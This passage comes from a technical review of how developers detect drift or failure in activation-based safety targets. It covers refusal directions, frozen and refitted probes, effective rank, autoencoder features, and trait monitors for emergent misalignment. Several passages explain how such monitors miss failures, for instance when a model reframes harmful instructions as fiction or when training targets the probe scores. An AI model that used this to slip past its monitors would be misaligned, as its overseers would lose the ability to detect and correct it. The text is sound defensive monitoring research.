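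The remaining harm arises when a measure changes along with what it measures. If the teacher becomes less safe along with the student, the distance between them can stay small while both move far from the original model. Freezing the teacher prevented this in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment. Keeping the labels fixed while a developer refits a probe similarly keeps the score's meaning the same as the activations change. But a frozen teacher also preserves any stable faults in the original model, so it doesn't protect against entrenchment.

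## How could a developer tell that the target has gone wrong?

Developers need several measurements to tell that the target has gone wrong, because each covers only part of the problem. Some show that the target has moved, and others show whether the network still separates the cases that the target depends on. Only tests with labels from outside the training loop show whether the target is still valid. The training loss can't reveal the failure, because it can fall just as fast in a run that collapses as in one that succeeds.

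### Movement and sampling noise

The simplest measure of drift is the cosine between the directions computed at two points in training. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. But developers compute each direction from a sample of prompts, so two estimates can differ even if the model hasn't changed.

Suppose the true means of the harmful and harmless activations are a distance D apart, and each of the d coordinates varies between prompts with a standard deviation of s. Averaging n prompts per group leaves a noise variance of s²/n in each coordinate of each mean. Subtracting one mean from the other doubles this, so over all the coordinates noise adds about 2ds²/n to the squared length of the estimated direction. Two independent estimates have only the true difference in common, so their dot product is D² on average. Their expected cosine is therefore about

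D² / (D² + 2ds²/n).

With d = 4,096, D = 16s and 32 prompts per group, as in ReFAT, both terms in the denominator are 256s², so the expected cosine is 0.5. A developer who expected a cosine of 1 would conclude that the direction had turned 60 degrees, even if the model hadn't changed. With 320 prompts per group, the expected cosine is 0.91.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) derives an equivalent formula, which simulations matched to within 0.0015. It measured separations of 0.84 to 1.56 standard deviations per coordinate in practice, compared with 0.25 in this example. At those larger separations, 32 prompts per group would give a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97.

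The noise also depends on the model and layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) resampled the prompts behind refusal directions in three model families and found cosines above 0.9 in most cases. The exceptions were the early and middle layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B models, where cosines were 0.7 to 0.8. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), most datasets needed about 150 samples to produce a direction whose cosine with the one computed from 500 samples was above 0.95.

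A developer can measure the noise directly by splitting the prompts in half and computing the cosine between the directions from the two halves. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this and uses the result, instead of 1, as the reference for its other cosines. Directions from half the prompts are noisier than a direction from the full set, so the cosine r between them is too low. The formula 2r/(1 + r) estimates what it would be with full-sized sets. In the example, halves of 16 prompts give 0.33, which corrects to 0.5.

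If the developer uses the same prompts at every checkpoint, the cosine is exactly 1 when the model hasn't changed. But the direction still includes a part specific to those prompts, which makes up half its squared length in the example. If training rotated the true difference by 90 degrees and left that part unchanged, the cosine would be 0.5 instead of 0, so the developer still needs a large sample of prompts.

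Noise and drift also look different over time. If a developer draws new prompts at each checkpoint, noise alone makes the cosine with the starting direction drop once, then level off. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* found a slow later drift, which noise alone wouldn't explain.

### Movement without damage, and damage without movement

A direction can stay nearly the same while its effect on behaviour changes. Labunets found that the refusal directions at successive stages of OLMo's post-training pointed almost the same way, but removing the direction reduced refusals much less in the model from the first stage than in models from later stages.

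An old direction can also keep working after the main one has moved. Coalson and Hong checked whether directions they had found during training still worked in the final versions of three models. In each model, seven or eight of these directions were still more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and four to six of them each made the model refuse many harmless requests when added on its own.

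*Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient* (Tonmoy, 2026) compares how much a model's text encodings move during fine-tuning with how useful they are, using models that encode text for search. It measures movement by counting how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours stay the same after fine-tuning.

| Model and training | Neighbours kept | Change in search quality, in points |
|---|---|---|
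| BERT, matching queries to passages | 32% | +16.0 |
| BERT, predicting hidden words | 84% | +1.2 |
| E5, matching queries to passages | 60% | −2.1 |
| E5, predicting hidden words | 43% | −10.2 |

The BERT and E5 rows use different search tests. In BERT, the training that moved the activations most also improved search most, while in E5 it harmed search most. Tonmoy concludes that these measures detect change but don't show whether the change is harmful.

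### Has the information moved or disappeared?

When a frozen probe starts to fail, fitting a new one to the current activations shows whether a linear probe can still detect the distinction. The new probe may recover only part of the lost performance.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested whether probes could read which item a prompt had paired with a given name. In its run of reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the frozen probe lost 0.150 in accuracy, and refitting recovered 0.078 of that loss.

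The paper warns that the gap doesn't separate rotation from lost information, so the recovered 0.078 can't simply be attributed to rotation, or the other 0.072 to lost information. A refitted probe might recover accuracy by using a different feature that also predicts the label. The information that seems lost might survive in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the new probe might have had too few examples. Tonmoy found that the accuracy of probes on identical activations varied by up to 28.5 percentage points, depending on the amount of training data and the fitting settings. A developer should therefore fit every probe in the same way.

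*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) offers broader evidence that ordinary fine-tuning mostly moves information within the activations rather than erasing it. Duan tested frozen probes for harmfulness, high stakes, private data and refusal on two models. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of tests. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, a drop that large occurred in at most 3.3% of tests. Private-data probes were the most fragile and refusal probes the least. In 42 sampled cases, newly fitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

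Duan also repaired old probes without labels. He ran the same prompts through the original and updated models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. He counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half its lost AUROC or returned above 0.70, and all 111 probes that needed repair met that standard. Because the map is fitted without labels, it can't pick out a new feature that predicts them, so its success is better evidence that the original feature moved than a refitted probe's success would be. However, none of this fine-tuning was aimed at defeating the probes, so the repair might not work as well after training against them.

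### Collapse and effective rank

Measuring the spread of each coordinate can miss dimensional collapse, so a developer should also measure effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations use.

The usual version is RankMe, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *RankMe*. The software puts the activations for many inputs into a matrix and computes its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the activations extend along a set of perpendicular directions. With pₖ as σₖ divided by the sum of all the singular values,

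RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, RankMe is m. In the earlier example, where two groups of images passed the spread test, RankMe is 1 because all the activations lie on one line. RankMe can't exceed the number of inputs, so a developer needs a large sample. Garrido and colleagues used 25,600 inputs.

Checking the rank is worthwhile even when the loss includes a penalty against collapse. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), one combination that included such a penalty, SIGReg, still settled at a low rank because another loss term was too strong.

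A high rank doesn't mean the activations are useful. Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same method. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen tested seven label-free measures on 260 vision models in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026). The reliability of all seven depended on the type of network and how it was trained.

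Effective rank can even rise as a network's clearest distinction between inputs weakens. Singular values of 10, 2 and 2, for example, give a RankMe of 2.2. If the strongest direction, which carries that distinction, shrinks until all three values are 2, RankMe rises to 3.

A similar mismatch appeared in real training runs. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small networks with a simplified LeJEPA recipe on artificial images generated from three known quantities, and measured how well a linear readout could recover those quantities at each checkpoint. In nine of ten runs, recovery improved, then abruptly worsened and never returned to its peak, while the loss kept trending down and RankMe rose.

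Kakati tracked eleven label-free measures, and on eight of them the declining runs scored better than comparable runs without a decline. He then tried three standard methods for detecting sudden changes. Even the best combination of measure and method, chosen in hindsight, detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs of their start, and it also gave false alarms. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe was no better than taking the last one. These results come from one image generator and small networks, so they don't show how common the problem is.

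Effective rank is also too coarse to check a target that depends on one distinction. If the activations use 1,000 directions equally and the one separating harmful from harmless prompts disappears, RankMe falls only from 1,000 to 999. The AUROC of a newly trained probe would show the loss much more clearly.

### Warning signs in self-distillation

When a model writes its own training text, a developer can also watch the text and the teacher's predictions. Guo and colleagues, who compared schedules for updating the teacher, suggest three signs that the target has gone wrong.

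One sign is how the KL divergence between student and teacher changes after a refresh, when the teacher is replaced with a copy of the student. Guo and colleagues report that the divergence jumps after a healthy refresh and then falls as the student adapts. After a harmful refresh, the divergence doesn't jump, and the student's entropy gradually rises.

A jump in the gap between the student and its target after a refresh seems to show that the context still changes the teacher's predictions, but not that it improves them. In the one-weight example, the teacher's context adds 1 to its prediction. After a long frozen period, the student has almost reached its target, so the gap is near zero. Refreshing the teacher with a copy of the student moves the target to 1 above the student, and the gap returns to 1 whether the student's weight is good or bad. A missing jump could mean that the context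 no longer matters, or that refreshes are so frequent that the gap never has time to close.

The average KL divergence is less useful. It was almost the same with a refresh every 8 steps (0.004) as with one every 50 (0.005), although the run with a refresh every 50 steps scored much higher.

Entropy is also ambiguous. After 300 steps on chemistry questions, a collapsed model that scored zero had an entropy of 0.53, while a working model that scored 0.765 had an entropy of 0.42. Guo and colleagues warn that entropy can be high while a model is exploring usefully and low because it is too constrained.

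The length of the longest responses gave the earliest warning. In the run with a refresh every two steps, the ratio of the longest response to the average began to grow about 12 steps before the average length jumped toward the limit of 8,192 tokens. But the ratio had also passed the warning level earlier in training, when only one to three of 64 responses reached the limit. During the later rise, unlike the earlier one, the average length was growing too.

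A developer should record when the ratio rises, because the warning can disappear. When the average response reached 6,690 tokens, the ratio could not exceed about 1.2, below the warning level of 3.2. The ratio can also give no warning of a collapse, as happened in the run without the reward gate.

Longer answers can also be a sign of success. Yin and colleagues got their best results when answers grew to more than four times their original length, so a developer who stopped training because of length alone would have ended a good run. It is better to use length and entropy as reasons to run a labelled test than as substitutes for one.

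### Changes that the raw activations hide

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and people can interpret many of the dictionary's features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used autoencoders fitted to the original Gemma 3 1B to track how fine-tuning changed it. The table compares the model at a late layer before and after training on 2,000 examples.

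| Training task | Cosine of raw activations | Cosine of autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Raw cosines can stay high because activations often share a large part. If the shared part has length 100 and the part that carries a distinction has length 10, turning the second part by 90 degrees still leaves a cosine of 0.99. The feature cosine may exaggerate the change, because a feature counts as active only above a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off. A cosine of 0.557 therefore doesn't mean that almost half the information has changed. Comparing it with the effect of a random change of the same size would make it easier to interpret.

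Chopra describes fine-tuning as rewriting parts of the activation space. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features active in different situations. They found that autoencoders fitted to base models still reconstructed the activations of chat models, performing only 7–9% worse. But where the two models' activations differed substantially, only 10–50% of the active features were the same.

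Galichin and colleagues tested this account on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts in the base model and the 64 that responded most in the chat model. The two sets shared only five features. A direction built from the chat model's set had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the measured refusal direction. Removing it still lowered the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, while removing a direction built from the base model's set lowered it to about 70%.

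If they are right, a developer should track which prompts activate existing features as well as look for new features. But an old dictionary may describe a new feature badly or miss it, so the developer should also track the dictionary's reconstruction error.

### Monitoring trait directions

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried to predict harmful behaviour directly from changes in activations. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful advice leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects. Their monitor works in four steps:

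1. Before fine-tuning, compute and freeze one direction for each of seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.
2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations.
3. Measure how far the average has moved along each direction, which gives seven numbers.
4. Use a predictor, fitted to earlier runs whose answers another model had judged, to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from those numbers.

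The test covered 468 checkpoints from training datasets that weren't used to fit the predictor. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, for an AUROC of 0.989. A predictor based on the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. One based on seven random directions missed 44%, so the choice of traits mattered.

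The monitor could also distinguish harmful training from harmless training on the same prompts. Training Llama on harmless answers moved its activations 72% as far as training it on dangerous ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high. Across four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

It rarely gave early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it first flagged a problem before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It is mainly useful for deciding when to run a more resource-intensive behavioural test.

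The monitor is also less reliable when training differs from the earlier runs. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when training updated all the weights instead of a small added set. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16% afterward. It also failed when the model was already misaligned at the start. Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the trait scores were not part of the training objective. Training on those scores could make them stop predicting behaviour.

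### Tests from outside the loop

A developer can't tell whether the target is still right by refitting the probe at every step, because refitting checks the probe only against the labelled examples used to fit it. Suppose those examples contain plainly worded harmful instructions, and training leads the model to present the same instructions as fiction. The refitted probe may still separate the old examples with an AUROC of 0.9 while scoring every new answer as harmless. The loss would then be zero even if 30 of 100 new answers were harmful stories. Testing the probe on held-out old examples wouldn't reveal this, because they are also plainly worded, so someone outside the training loop has to label the model's new answers.

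The sample has to be large enough to find rare failures. If 2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 has a 0.2% chance. Labelling only the answers that the probe flags would miss the harmful answers that it fails to flag, which are the ones this test is meant to find.

A test also loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to make decisions. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer tests each one on 100 cases. If their random errors are independent, the best score will average about 87%. The developer can use one set of cases to choose a checkpoint and another, unused until the end, to measure its accuracy.

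The final test should compare the trained model with the original, because a student and its teacher can become less safe together, as they did in the experiments on progressive misalignment. It should also measure the behaviour that matters, using prompts unlike those in training.

Causal interventions test whether behaviour depends on a direction. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks the length and angle of the refusal direction during fine-tuning, and also removes each checkpoint's own direction to see how far refusal falls. A random direction of the same size is a useful control. In one experiment in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, pushing the activations toward the correct answer fixed 239 of a model's 298 errors. Pushing them toward the answer that a probe had read fixed 56, and a random direction fixed 12. Pushing in the correct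 direction could therefore change the output, but the probe was poor at identifying that direction.

A developer still has to compare the result of an intervention with the aim of training. If removing a refusal direction has little effect, the direction may no longer represent refusal. But ReFAT trains a model to refuse even when that direction is removed, so the same result can mean the training worked. Only a test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests can distinguish the two cases.

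### Reading the measurements together

The interpretations in this table are inferences from the evidence above, and nobody has tested them together as a protocol.

| Reading | Likeliest interpretation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Directions differ between checkpoints about as much as between halves of the prompts | Sampling noise | Use more prompts |
| Directions differ more than that, the frozen probe fails and a new probe works | Rotation | Test the new probe on the model's own answers, with outside labels |
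| Frozen and new probes both score near 0.5 | Loss of the distinction, or a form that linear probes can't read | Fit a non-linear probe |
| Spread is near zero, or effective rank falls sharply | Collapse | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Effective rank is steady or rising, but new probes get worse | Loss of one distinction among many | Find out which labelled cases the probes now confuse |
| KL doesn't jump after a refresh that follows a long frozen period, and both the average and longest responses grow | A teacher that no longer corrects the student | Stop refreshing and run a labelled test |
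| A new probe works, but removing its direction affects behaviour no more than removing a random one | A property that the model represents but may not use | Test the behaviour directly |
| The loss is low and the refitted probe works, but outside labels show bad answers | An invalid target | Change the labels or the target |
| Activations move, but new labelled cases and behavioural tests show no decline | Harmless drift | Keep testing |
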